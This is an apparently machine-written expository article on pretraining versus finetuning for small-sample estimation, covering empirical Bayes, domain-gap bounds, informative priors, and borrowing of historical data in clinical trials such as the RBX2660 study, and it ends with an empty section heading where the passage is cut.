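# Pretraining against task-specific data in small samples: the trade-off between domain mismatch and finetuning error

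## The estimation problem: many tasks and few observations of each

A machine-learning model can be trained in two stages, pretraining and finetuning. In pretraining, it learns from plentiful data that resemble the eventual task but do not come from it, such as general text, records from a neighbouring market or the output of a simulator. In finetuning, developers adjust it on a smaller sample from the task itself. If the pretraining data differ from the task, the model starts out fitted to a slightly different problem, and the resulting error is called the domain gap. A small finetuning sample adds a second error, because the model fits noise in the sample along with its real patterns. Developers can also skip pretraining and estimate everything from the task's own data, and statisticians have worked on how to do that well since the 1950s.

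The choice matters in online retail, where a shop with thousands of products has to decide how much of each to order but has seen hardly any sales of most of them. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how little data there can be. Of more than 75,000 products that the Chinese marketplace Tmall listed between May and July 2018, over 21.6% drew fewer than ten unique visitors a day on average, and more than 14.3% drew at most one. The fashion company Shein reportedly launches up to 10,000 new items a day, in first batches of about 100 units. Many of these items sell for only about 40 days, so their selling period is nearly over by the time they have a sales history.

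Zhang and colleagues propose pretraining a small transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) on simulated products and then finetuning it on real ones. They bound the finetuned model's error by the smaller of the domain gap and the finetuning error, plus a term for the limits of the network. Both the meaning of this bound and whether it holds depend on some definitions from statistics.

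### Two layers of chance

Suppose the retailer has N products. Product i has a true mean demand θ_i, which nobody observes, and a single sales figure d_i. The hierarchical model that Zhang and colleagues use links the two:

θ_i ~ G

d_i | θ_i ~ N(θ_i, σ²), for i = 1, …, N

In the upper line, the true means come independently from a distribution G, the target prior. A prior describes a quantity before anyone has seen data on it, and here G is the spread of true means across the catalogue. The lower line adds noise, so each sales figure follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its product's true mean, with variance σ². The retailer knows σ² but not G, which may have any shape. In the full model each θ_i can be a list of several parameters, but one number per product is enough for the explanation here.

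Assuming one observation per product loses little generality, because the average of K observations of a product behaves like a single observation with variance σ²/K.

### The best possible rule

An estimator is a rule that turns the sales figure d into an estimate T(d) of the true mean θ. Its mean squared error is the average of (T(d) − θ)² over the noise and over the catalogue. For one product with a fixed θ, the mean squared error over the noise equals squared bias plus variance. The bias is the gap between the rule's average estimate and θ, and the variance measures how much the estimate varies around its own average from one noisy figure to the next. The raw sales figure has no bias, but its variance is the full noise variance σ². Pulling every estimate towards a central value adds some bias but reduces the variance.

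If someone did know G, there would be a best rule, and a short argument finds it. Fix a sales figure d and consider all the products that might have produced it. Their true means have a distribution of their own, the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the observation. Any single guess t then has expected squared error

E[(t − θ)² | d] = Var(θ | d) + (t − E[θ | d])².

The variance term does not depend on t, and the other term is zero when t equals the posterior mean, E[θ | d]. No estimator therefore has a smaller mean squared error than the posterior mean under G. The statistician Herbert Robbins made this argument in 1956 for an arbitrary prior. The posterior mean under G is called the oracle rule because only someone who knew G could compute it.

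The excess error of any other estimator is its mean squared error minus that of the oracle rule. Averaging the identity above over d gives it a convenient form:

excess error of T = E[(T(d) − E[θ | d])²].

So the excess error is the average squared distance between two rules, and the true means no longer appear in it. Efron (2019) derives the same identity in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* and calls the excess error regret. For a finetuned model, the average also runs over the possible finetuning samples.

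### The many-products example

In the simplest useful case, G is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The retailer has two pieces of evidence about a product's true mean, the catalogue mean μ and the product's sales figure d. They deserve equal weight because the spread of the catalogue and the noise in the figure have the same variance, so the oracle rule is (d + μ)/2. If μ is 10 and a product sold 13, the best estimate of its true mean is 11.5. With a general prior variance γ² and noise variance σ², the weight on d is γ²/(γ² + σ²), so a sales figure counts for less when it is noisier or the catalogue is more uniform. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke, 2025) works through this formula as its test case.

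| Rule | Squared bias at θ | Variance | Average error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure, d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Catalogue mean, μ | (θ − μ)² | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Oracle rule, (d + μ)/2 | (θ − μ)²/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Using the raw figure d and ignoring it in favour of the mean μ give the same average squared error here, and using their midpoint halves that error. The distance formula confirms that the raw figure's excess error is 0.5. The rules d and (d + μ)/2 differ by (d − μ)/2, and d has variance 2 across the catalogue (1 from the spread of true means and 1 from noise), so the average squared difference between the rules is 2/4, or 0.5.

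These are averages, and the oracle rule does worse for some products. For a product with true mean θ, the error is (θ − μ)²/4 + 1/4, which exceeds 1 when θ is more than about 1.73 from μ. This is true of roughly one product in twelve. The estimate for an unusual best-seller is too low on average.

Knowing the prior also helps less as each product gets more figures. With K figures per product, the plain average has error 1/K and the oracle rule has error 1/(K + 1), a special case of a formula in *Empirical Bayes mean estimation with nonparametric errors via order statistic regression* (2019). Knowing the prior therefore reduces the error from 1 to 0.5 at K = 1, but only from 0.1 to 0.091 at K = 10.

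### Learning the prior from the catalogue

Retailers do not know G, but those with many products have indirect evidence about it, because sales across the catalogue reflect the spread of the true means. Empirical Bayes, which Robbins named, uses all N observations to approximate the oracle rule for each product.

Count data show most plainly how this can work. Suppose sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The posterior mean for a product that sold x units is then

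(x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x),

where f(x) is the probability that a product from the catalogue sells x units. The prior G enters only through f, and the retailer can estimate f from its own records. If 1,000 products sold nothing and 300 sold one unit, the estimate for a product with no sales is 0.3 units and not zero. Normal data have a counterpart, which Efron calls Tweedie's formula: the posterior mean is d plus σ² times the slope of log f at d. In the many-products example that slope is −(d − μ)/2, which gives back (d + μ)/2.

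Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) point out in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* that simple ratios of counts are numerically unstable. A common alternative is to estimate the prior first. The nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimator, for instance, finds the prior G that makes the observed data most probable, without assuming a shape for G, and then computes posterior means as if G were the true prior.

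With enough tasks, an empirical Bayes rule can come close to the oracle, which uses the true distribution of the means. Efron placed 1,500 true means in two separate clusters and added noise of variance 1. The raw observations had error 1, the oracle had 0.563, and an empirical Bayes rule that had to estimate the distribution had 0.571. With 150 means instead of 1,500, the empirical Bayes rule's excess error over the oracle rose about tenfold, from 0.008 to 0.08. The rule was still far more accurate than the raw observations, but the added error from not knowing the prior was no longer negligible.

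Good average accuracy does not establish that the tasks belong together. Efron imagines that one cluster holds traffic accidents and the other flood damage claims. An insurer planning next year's rates might still gain from pooling them, but someone estimating a single flood claim would not want traffic accidents in the prior. The same doubt applies to a retailer that pools umbrellas with phone cases, and assuming a single G for the whole catalogue hides it.

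Zhang and colleagues also object that learning the prior from the data alone requires heavy computation when each task has many parameters, and that it is fragile when observations are few and noisy because it starts with no information about G. Efron's smaller experiment gives some support to the second objection, but 150 products were enough there to capture most of the available gain, so the argument for outside information depends on cases with smaller samples or harder priors.

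### Pretraining as a way to learn a Bayes rule

Pretraining brings in outside information through simulation. The retailer chooses a pretraining prior, G_pre, that reflects its beliefs about the catalogue, drawn from managers' experience, published models or past seasons. A computer draws many true means from G_pre and adds noise to each to produce a sales figure. The true means are known for every simulated product because the computer generated them. A neural network estimates these means from the simulated figures, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared difference between the estimates and the true means. In their inventory simulations, Zhang and colleagues generated about 16 million observations for pretraining, compared with 500 real ones.

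The argument for the posterior mean also applies with G_pre in place of G. Among simulated products with the same sales figure d, the single number closest to the true means, in average squared distance, is their average. As the number of simulations grows, that average approaches the posterior mean under G_pre. A sufficiently flexible network that minimises the squared error therefore learns to compute this posterior mean for every d, without being programmed to use Bayes' theorem. In the many-products example, a network pretrained on true means from N(μ_pre, 1) learns the rule (d + μ_pre)/2, whatever the real μ is.

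Statisticians used this construction before anyone applied it to retail. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and Huser, 2022) stresses that the loss determines what the network learns. Squared error leads to the posterior mean, and absolute error leads to the posterior median. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on simulated datasets with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and obtained an approximation to the whole predictive distribution. Their method only requires sampling from the prior, so a user can encode beliefs that would be very hard to handle with formulas.

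The match with the posterior mean is exact only in an idealised limit. Rödder and colleagues split the error of a network trained this way into the error of the Bayes rule itself, an approximation error from the network's limited flexibility, and an error from the finite number of simulated pairs. More simulation reduces the last error but takes more computing time. The proof of the match in *Neural networks as optimal estimators to marginalize over baryonic effects* (2020), a cosmology paper, also requires every possible observation to have positive probability in the training set. Normal noise satisfies this in theory. In practice, the network will have trained on almost no examples like a real product that sells far more than any simulated one, and its estimate for that product may be far from any posterior mean.

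The transformer of Zhang and colleagues takes the figures for all products as input together, so it could in principle use one product's sales to improve the estimate for another. But if every simulated dataset comes from the same G_pre, the prior is fixed and the best estimate for product i depends on d_i alone. Other products become informative only when the prior itself varies from one simulated dataset to the next. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a prior on priors.

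### Finetuning with few parameters

Finetuning continues training the pretrained network on real observations. The retailer has sales figures for its real products but not their true means, so it cannot compute the squared error directly. Zhang and colleagues instead use a loss that depends only on the observations and the network's outputs. Its expected value has the same minimiser as the mean squared error.

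They also restrict how much of the network can change by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W_0, with d_out rows and d_in columns. Full finetuning can alter all d_in × d_out entries. LoRA freezes W_0 and adds to it a product BA, where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and the rank r is a small number the developer chooses. Only A and B change during training, so each matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in full finetuning. B starts at zero, so finetuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. However, BA can change the layer's output along only r directions, so LoRA cannot make a correction that needs more. Even so, the finetuning in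 the inventory simulations adjusted about 6,000 parameters on 500 real sales observations, or about twelve parameters per observation.

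## When an informative prior beats an estimate from the data alone

Pretraining supplies a starting belief about a task, and observations from the task then correct it. Whether the belief helps depends on how wrong it is, how much weight it gets and how many observations there are. For a single unknown mean, exact formulas describe this dependence.

Suppose a retailer's weekly sales of a product have mean θ and standard deviation σ. The retailer has n weeks of sales figures and a manager's guess, m, which misses θ by δ. If the retailer uses only the guess, the squared error is δ², regardless of n. If it uses the average of the n figures, the estimate is unbiased and has variance σ²/n. This average is a purely empirical estimator because it uses only data from the task itself, without pretraining or an informative prior.

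The guess is more accurate as long as δ² is less than σ²/n. The two errors are equal at the crossover sample size:

n = σ²/δ²

With σ = 10 and δ = 2, the crossover comes at 100/4 = 25 weeks. After four weeks the average still has a squared error of 25, against 4 for the guess, and after 100 weeks its squared error is down to 1. Many of Shein's short-lived items would be gone long before their average sales became as accurate as the guess. Because the crossover depends on the square of δ, it comes at 100 weeks for a guess that is off by 1 and at four weeks for a guess that is off by 5.

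### Letting the data correct the guess

A fixed guess wastes the sales figures. A normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ makes use of both, and its posterior mean is a weighted average of the sales average x̄ and the guess:

w x̄ + (1 − w) m, where w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

A network pretrained on simulated products with true means from N(m, τ²) would learn this same rule. Its bias is (1 − w)δ and its variance is w²σ²/n, so its squared error is

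w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²δ².

This is smaller than σ²/n, the error of the sales average, when (1 − w)²δ² < (1 − w²)σ²/n. Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² leaves

δ² < [(1 + w)/(1 − w)] × σ²/n.

The fraction in square brackets equals 1 + 2nτ²/σ², so the condition becomes

δ² < 2τ² + σ²/n.

With σ = 10 and τ = 1, the right-hand side is 27 at n = 4, so the prior helps if the guess is off by less than about 5.2. At n = 100, the right-hand side is 3 and that limit falls to about 1.7.

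The term σ²/n shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but 2τ² stays constant. A prior with τ of at least |δ|/√2 therefore beats the sales average at every sample size. If τ is smaller, the sales average becomes equally accurate at n = σ²/(δ² − 2τ²). For a guess that is off by 2, a prior with τ = 1 delays the crossover from 25 weeks to 50, and any τ above about 1.41 removes it.

| Squared error when σ = 10 and δ = 2 | n = 4 | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
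|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prior with τ = 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Prior with τ = 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Sales average | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The priors help most when there are few weeks of data. With four weeks, either prior cuts the error of the sales average by about 85%, but with 400 weeks the better prior cuts it by only 6%.

### Accuracy and confidence

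A prior can be good or bad in its accuracy and, separately, in its confidence. Its accuracy depends on where its centre lies, which δ measures, and its confidence depends on how narrow it is, which τ measures. With 25 weeks of sales and σ = 10, the sales average has an error of 4, and four priors compare with it as follows.

| Squared error at n = 25 | Confident prior (τ = 1) | Vague prior (τ = 5) |
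|---|---|---|
| Guess exactly right (δ = 0) | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| Guess off by 6 (δ = 6) | 23.2 | 3.7 |

The vague prior improves on the sales average even when the guess is off by 6, but the improvement is small when the guess is right. The confident prior removes 96% of the error when the guess is right, but makes the error almost six times as large when the guess is off by 6.

More data do not reduce this harm at first. At 100 weeks, the confident prior that is off by 6 gives an error about nine times that of the sales average, a larger ratio than at 25 weeks. The sales average improves quickly between those points, while the prior still has half the weight at 100 weeks. By 10,000 weeks, the error is only a third larger than that of the sales average. A confident but badly wrong prior therefore does the most harm, relative to the sales average, at intermediate sample sizes. With only one or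 two observations it would still have helped, because the sales average was so inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most when domain knowledge is accurate and real data are extremely limited. The single-mean case supports this, provided that "accurate" applies to the spread of the simulated products as well as their centre. A developer who doubts the centre can simulate a wider range of products as protection, but the gain will be smaller if the centre was right.

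### Samaniego and Reneau's contest

Statisticians have long argued over whether subjective beliefs belong in an estimate. Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, ask which priors let a Bayesian estimate a parameter more accurately than a frequentist. The Bayesian uses a prior of their own choosing, called the operational prior, while the frequentist uses the best available rule based on the data alone. The parameter is drawn from a true prior that neither of them knows, and the more accurate estimate is the one with the smaller expected squared error.

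Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, set out the answer for a single true value. The Bayesian's estimate is a weighted average, with weight a on the frequentist estimate and 1 − a on a prior guess. Let Δ be the squared miss of the guess divided by the variance of the frequentist estimate. The Bayesian then wins exactly when

Δ < (1 + a)/(1 − a).

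This is the same condition as before, with a in place of w, but it no longer requires normal data. It applies to any unbiased estimate that the Bayesian averages with a guess, including a sample proportion. *A Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Estimation* (Samaniego, 2010) solves explicitly for the threshold under quite general conditions.

The right-hand side is never below 1, so if the guess is within one standard deviation of the frequentist estimate from the truth, the Bayesian estimate wins with any weight on the guess, even if it ignores the data. The right-hand side also grows without limit as a approaches 1, so a small enough weight on any guess, however bad, improves the estimate. A guess three standard deviations from the truth still helps if the data get more than 80% of the weight. Neath and Langenfeld write that the Bayesian loses only by being both "misguided"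 and "stubborn", which means making a poor guess and giving it too much weight.

Samaniego tested this on 99 students, who estimated the proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's novel *Of Human Bondage* that began with a word of six or more letters. Each student gave a guess and a weight for it. The frequentist estimate was the proportion in a random sample of ten pages. The true proportion was 0.30. The students' estimates beat the frequentist one in 88 of the 99 cases, and 66 of the guesses beat it without any data.

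Those numbers depend a good deal on the small sample. With ten pages, the sample proportion has a standard deviation of 0.145, so any guess between about 0.16 and 0.45 beats it without using the data. With 100 pages, the guess would need to be within about 0.05 of the truth. One student guessed 0.73, which is far too high, but put 80% of the weight on the data, and the combined estimate still beat the sample proportion. With ten pages, that weighting treats the guess as 2.5 pages of evidence. If the student had kept counting the guess as 2.5 pages as the sample grew, the sample proportion would have become the better estimate at 14 pages.

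A prior can also improve estimates while making the stated uncertainty less reliable. Neath and Langenfeld used the same 99 priors to compare 95% intervals, with a score that penalised intervals for their length and in proportion to how far they missed the true value. The students' intervals scored better in 90 cases, but 14 of those 90 had less than a 95% chance of containing the true proportion, and one had only a 69% chance.

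### Counting a prior in observations

The valuation of a guess at 2.5 pages is an example of an effective prior sample size. For a normal mean it is n₀ = σ²/τ², and the posterior mean becomes

(n x̄ + n₀ m)/(n + n₀).

The prior acts like n₀ extra observations whose average is m. With σ = 10, a prior with τ = 1 counts as 100 weeks of sales, and one with τ = 5 counts as 4.

The value of n₀ that minimises the squared error is σ²/δ², which is also the crossover sample size of the fixed guess. A guess that is off by 2 is as accurate as the average of 25 weeks of sales, and it is best counted as 25 weeks of data. Counting it as up to 50 weeks still beats the sales average at every n. Above 50, the sales average has the smaller error once n is large enough.

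The spread of the simulated products determines how heavily the rule weights the prior. A larger simulation lets the network learn that rule more precisely but does not change n₀.

Medical regulators use the same measure, effective sample size, when a new trial borrows results from an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), describes it as the number of patients in the new trial's population who would carry as much information as the prior. This can exceed the number of patients in the old study. Suppose the old study had 50 patients whose outcomes had a standard deviation of 10, and the new population has a standard deviation of 20. The old average is then as precise as an average of 200 new patients.

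Effective sample size measures only precision, so a precise study has a high effective sample size even if it enrolled the wrong patients. The FDA therefore asks companies to justify the relevance of old data separately, considering differences in the patients, in how doctors measured outcomes, and in standard care since then.

The draft also warns against giving adult results full weight in a children's trial. The adult data alone would often meet the usual criteria for success and could outweigh whatever the children's trial found. The draft often suggests keeping the prior centred near the adult benefit but making it wider to reflect lower confidence. One way to do this is a power prior, which counts each old patient as a fixed fraction of a new one. Other methods automatically reduce the weight of the old data when old and new results disagree.

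### Prior-data conflict and a borrowed trial

Prior-data conflict occurs when the observed data would be surprising if the prior were right. In the normal case, the prior implies that the sales average has mean m and variance τ² + σ²/n. An average more than 2√(τ² + σ²/n) from m is a warning that the prior may be wrong.

The check works poorly in small samples. Suppose σ = 10, τ = 1 and the guess is off by 6. With four observations, this prior does harm because the error exceeds the limit of 5.2, but the check raises an alarm only about one time in five. With 100 observations, it almost always raises one. The check can miss a harmful prior because harm starts when δ² exceeds 2τ² + σ²/n, which is at most twice the variance used in the check. A harmful prior may therefore be little more than one standard deviation away from typical data.

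A trial of RBX2660 shows how borrowing can help when patients are hard to recruit. RBX2660, sold as Rebyota, is made from donated stool and is meant to stop infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* from coming back. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company had planned two large trials but struggled to recruit, because patients could get similar transplants without the risk of a placebo. With the FDA's agreement, the company ran one phase 3 trial and combined the results with those of an earlier phase 2 study. The statistical model borrowed data from both the treated patients and the placebo patients in the earlier study.

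| Patients free of recurrence after eight weeks | Placebo | RBX2660 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 study | 44.2% (19 of 43) | 64.1% (25 of 39) | 19.9 points |
| Phase 3 trial | 62.4% (53 of 85) | 71.2% (126 of 177) | 8.8 points |
| Model estimate for phase 3, with borrowing | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 points |

Borrowing raised the estimated benefit by about half, and nearly all of the change came from the placebo group. Its estimated success rate fell by 4.9 points, about as much as if 31 of the 43 old placebo patients had joined the new trial. The two observed placebo rates differ by about two standard errors, so the conflict between them is borderline. They may differ because the old placebo patients were more likely to relapse. According to the FDA's briefing document on the treatment, the phase 2 study generally required at least two earlier recurrences, while the phase 3 trial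 required only one.

With the borrowed data, the model gave a 99.1% probability that RBX2660 was better than placebo. This passed the threshold of about 97.5% that the FDA had accepted as equivalent to one successful trial, but not the threshold of about 99.9% for the equivalent of two. Without borrowing, the difference of 8.8 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so the probability would have been roughly 92%, below both thresholds. The FDA approved the treatment in 2022. Nobody knows the true success rates, so we can't tell from the trial whether borrowing brought the estimate closer to them.

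The earlier study at least had its own randomised comparison. According to the draft guidance, borrowing from such comparisons is safer than borrowing from historical controls alone, because it typically requires fewer and more plausible assumptions. A drug's effect relative to placebo may be similar across trials even when the success rate on placebo differs.

### When nobody knows the size of the miss

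This condition is hard to use in practice because it depends on δ, and a retailer who knew δ could subtract it from the guess and have the exact answer. The gap between the guess and the sales average estimates δ with a standard error of σ/√n, but at the crossover sample size this standard error is as large as δ itself. So at the point where the retailer ought to abandon the fixed guess, the retailer can barely tell from the sales figures that it is wrong.

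A cautious retailer might therefore prefer the sales average, whose error is σ²/n whatever the true mean is. De Luca (2025) notes in *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model* that the average is the only estimator of a single normal mean with the smallest possible worst-case error. No other estimator does at least as well for every true mean and better for some. A prior that lowers the error for some true means therefore raises it for others, and a retailer who uses one has to believe that the truth is probably where the error is lower.

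The same disagreement exists in drug regulation, which traditionally caps the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* reports recent proofs that, under the standard version of this cap, borrowing historical controls cannot raise a trial's chance of detecting a real benefit. Viele argues that borrowing can still be the better choice if the aim is to reduce the share of positive conclusions that are false. The FDA's draft also advises against judging the strength of a prior by how much it raises the traditional error rate, because that rate is calculated as if the drug had no effect, while the prior assumes it has one.

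The condition on δ² is still useful because it requires only an upper limit on the miss. A manager who doesn't know how far off the guess is may still be confident that it is off by no more than 6 units, and a prior with τ = 4.3 then beats the sales average at every sample size. However, this wider prior helps less if the guess is exactly right, with an error at 25 weeks of 2.7, compared with 0.16 for a prior with τ = 1. The FDA asks companies to do something similar before a trial starts by simulating results under a range of plausible conflicts between old and new data, including one in which the drug has no effect.

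A retailer with many products does not need a limit for each one. Because the posterior mean's error rises in proportion to δ², the same condition applies to the average error across a catalogue, with the mean squared miss in place of δ². The prior therefore reduces the average error at every sample size as long as the typical miss (the root mean square) is no more than 1.41 times τ. If a manager's typical miss were 7 units but she claimed it was 5, the prior would still reduce the average error, though it would make the estimates for some products worse.

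The retailer can check this by measuring how far old guesses were from the eventual sales of products that now have long histories. But these products tend to be the ones that sold well, and guesses about new or obscure items may be further off.

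## The domain gap: what a mismatched pretraining distribution costs

A manager can miss each product by a different amount, but a pretrained network applies one rule to the whole catalogue. The cost of pretraining it on the wrong products is therefore an average over the catalogue. Zhang and colleagues define this cost, the domain gap, by comparing two ideal rules. One is the oracle rule, T*. The other, T_pre, is the posterior mean under the pretraining prior, G_pre, which is the rule that ideal pretraining produces. The domain gap is the excess error of T_pre on real products:

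domain gap = E[(T_pre(d) − T*(d))²], averaged over real sales figures d.

The average runs over real sales figures, so disagreements between the two rules at figures that never occur don't add to the gap. The gap is the excess error a developer would get by pretraining perfectly on G_pre and then using the network without finetuning.

### The gap as a difference between slopes

With normal noise, Tweedie's formula turns the gap into a comparison of two curves. Let f(d) be the density of sales figures across the catalogue. It is an average of normal densities with variance σ², one centred at each true mean θ. At the point d, the density centred at θ has a slope of (θ − d)/σ² times its height. Averaging these slopes over G gives f′(d). Dividing by f(d) then weights each θ by its share of the total height at d, which is its posterior probability, so

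f′(d)/f(d) = (E[θ | d] − d)/σ².

The left-hand side is the slope of log f, so this is Tweedie's formula rearranged.

If the density is rising at d, more products lie just above d than just below it. A figure of d is then more likely to have come from a higher mean than from a lower one, so the estimate moves up.

The formula holds for both priors. Subtracting one posterior mean from the other cancels d and leaves

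domain gap = σ⁴ × E[(slope of log f_pre − slope of log f_G)²],

where f_G is the density of real sales figures and f_pre is the density of simulated ones. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Sharp regret-Hellinger bounds for Gaussian empirical Bayes via polynomial approximation*, give this formula for σ = 1. The average squared difference in slopes is also known as the Fisher divergence. According to *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012), it is zero only if the two densities agree, and it can change when they swap places.

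### A wrong centre and a wrong spread

In the many-products example, the true means follow N(μ, 1) and the noise variance is 1, so the slope of log f_G is −(d − μ)/2. If the developer centres the simulated products at μ + δ instead, the two slopes differ by δ/2 at every d, and the domain gap is δ²/4. The raw sales figure has an excess error of 0.5, so the pretrained rule is no better than the raw figure once δ reaches √2, or about 1.41.

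This gap depends on the number of figures per product but not on the number of products. With K figures per product, the gap is δ²/(K + 1)². For δ = √2, it falls from 0.5 at K = 1 to 0.02 at K = 9. The plain average improves even faster, reaching an excess error of 0.011 at K = 9.

The developer may also get the spread wrong. If the simulated means have variance τ², the pretrained rule puts weight w = τ²/(τ² + 1) on the sales figure, and the gap becomes

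2(w − ½)² + (1 − w)²δ².

| Domain gap | δ = 0 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spread half the true one (τ = 0.5) | 0.18 | 2.74 | 10.42 |
| Correct spread (τ = 1) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Simulated spread twice the true one (τ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

If the centre is right, halving the spread produces exactly the same gap as doubling it, and no error in the spread can produce a gap larger than 0.5. If the centre is off by 2, the gap is eight times larger for the narrow simulation than for the wide one.

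### Bounding the gap by a distance

These calculations require knowing G. For the general case, Zhang and colleagues bound the gap by the distance between the real and simulated sales figures. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = ½ ∫ (√f_G − √f_pre)² = 1 − ∫ √(f_G × f_pre),

which is 0 for identical densities and 1 for densities that do not overlap at all. Their Theorem 1 states that, for some constant C,

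domain gap ≤ C × H² × (1 − log H)^max(3, p),

where p is the number of parameters per product. The theorem assumes that far from zero the densities of both priors fall off at least as fast as a normal density. Normal priors, mixtures of normals and densities on a bounded range all qualify.

The logarithmic factor arises because two densities can have nearly the same height everywhere but different slopes if one has small ripples. Normal noise smooths out most ripples but not all. Jiang and Zhang (2009), in *General maximum likelihood empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, proved the original one-parameter bound with a cubed logarithm, which they called crude, and had to modify the posterior mean slightly. Chen and Wu removed the modification for light-tailed priors and reduced the cube to little more than the first power. They approximated the difference between the densities with polynomials,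 whose slopes cannot be large unless the polynomials themselves are. They credit the initial insight to interactions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Chen and Wu also constructed pairs of priors for which some logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

For a simulation with the right spread and the wrong centre, H² is 1 − exp(−δ²/16), which allows a direct check of Theorem 1.

| Miss in the centre, δ | Domain gap | H² | Gap divided by H² | Theorem 1's bound if C = 1 |
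|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.118 | 4.3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.632 | 6.3 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.982 | 16.3 | 1.01 |

For small misses, the gap is about four times H², so the bound has the right form and holds in this example without the logarithm. For large misses, H² levels off at 1 while the gap keeps growing, so no single C works for every δ. This is consistent with the theorem because moving G_pre further away changes the constants in the tail assumption, and C can grow with them.

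Zhang and colleagues state only that some C exists. Such a C always exists for any one pair of different priors with a finite gap, so the theorem is informative only if C depends only on the tail constants and p. Chen and Wu state this dependence explicitly in their version. A developer can conclude that the gap shrinks almost in proportion to H² as a simulation improves, but cannot calculate the gap for a particular simulation from the theorem.

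### A large distance that does no harm

Suppose the true means, measured from the catalogue average, follow N(0, 1), and the noise variance is 1. The developer wrongly believes that nearly all products sell about 20 units more, so the pretraining prior puts weight 0.99 on N(20, 1) and 0.01 on N(0, 1). The two clusters hardly overlap, so H² is 1 − √0.01, or 0.9, close to its maximum.

Yet the domain gap is less than a billionth. A product with a sales figure of 3 has prior odds of 99 to 1 of belonging to the far cluster, but that figure is e⁷⁰ times more likely to come from the near one. The posterior mean is therefore 1.5, the same as the oracle's estimate. The far cluster noticeably affects the estimate only for figures near 9.5 or above, almost seven standard deviations from the centre of the real catalogue. If the developer had put all the weight on N(20, 1), the gap would have been 100.

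Large distances are therefore not evidence of harm. The small weight on the truth sufficed here because a single sales figure is enough to identify a product's cluster. If the false cluster were centred at 4 instead of 20, H² would fall to about 0.6, but the gap would rise to about 1.8, more than three times the excess error of the raw figure. If the clusters stayed 20 apart but the noise standard deviation increased to 10, the gap would rise to about 290, nearly three times the raw figure's entire error of 100.

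A formula in *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) explains this sensitivity to noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of mismatch, is the sum of the Fisher divergences over all levels of added noise. In the example with clusters 20 apart, almost all of that sum comes from noise levels above the retailer's.

*Stein's unbiased risk estimate and Hyvärinen's score matching* (2025) shows that a small gap implies a small distance if both priors lie within a fixed range. But the constant in that result depends on the range, and for clusters 20 apart it would have to exceed a billion.

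### A small distance that does harm

Now suppose that 1% of real products are best-sellers. The true means follow N(0, 1) with weight 0.99 and N(20, 1) with weight 0.01, but the developer simulates only N(0, 1). H² is just 0.005. The pretrained rule halves every sales figure, so a best-seller with a figure of 20 gets an estimate of 10, which is 10 below the oracle's. A squared difference of 100 on 1% of products gives a domain gap of about 1, twice the excess error of the raw figure. The logarithmic factor in Theorem 1, which multiplies H² by almost 49, is needed here.

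If 1% of the simulated products are best-sellers and the real catalogue has none, H² is still 0.005 but the gap is practically zero. Simulating a kind of product that does not exist therefore widens the gap much less than leaving out one that does.

Chen and Wu use a similar construction to show why the bound needs a condition on the tails. They move a small cluster further and further away while reducing its weight. If the priors are known only to have bounded variance, the gap can be of order H, which is much larger than H² when H is small. The tail assumption in Theorem 1 rules out the exponential distribution, although Zhang and colleagues use one as a target in their simulations. Chen and Wu's bound covers exponential tails, but with a larger logarithmic factor.

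Jiang and Zhang's modified posterior mean offers some protection. In Tweedie's formula, the correction to d is σ² f′(d)/f(d). They replace the denominator with a small constant, ρ, wherever f(d) is below ρ. If a sales figure is nearly impossible under the pretraining prior, the correction almost disappears and the estimate is close to the raw figure. With ρ = 0.001, this reduces the gap in the best-seller example from 1 to less than 0.01. The developer needs only f_pre to do this, and can compute it before seeing any real data.

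### Covariate shift and additive bounds

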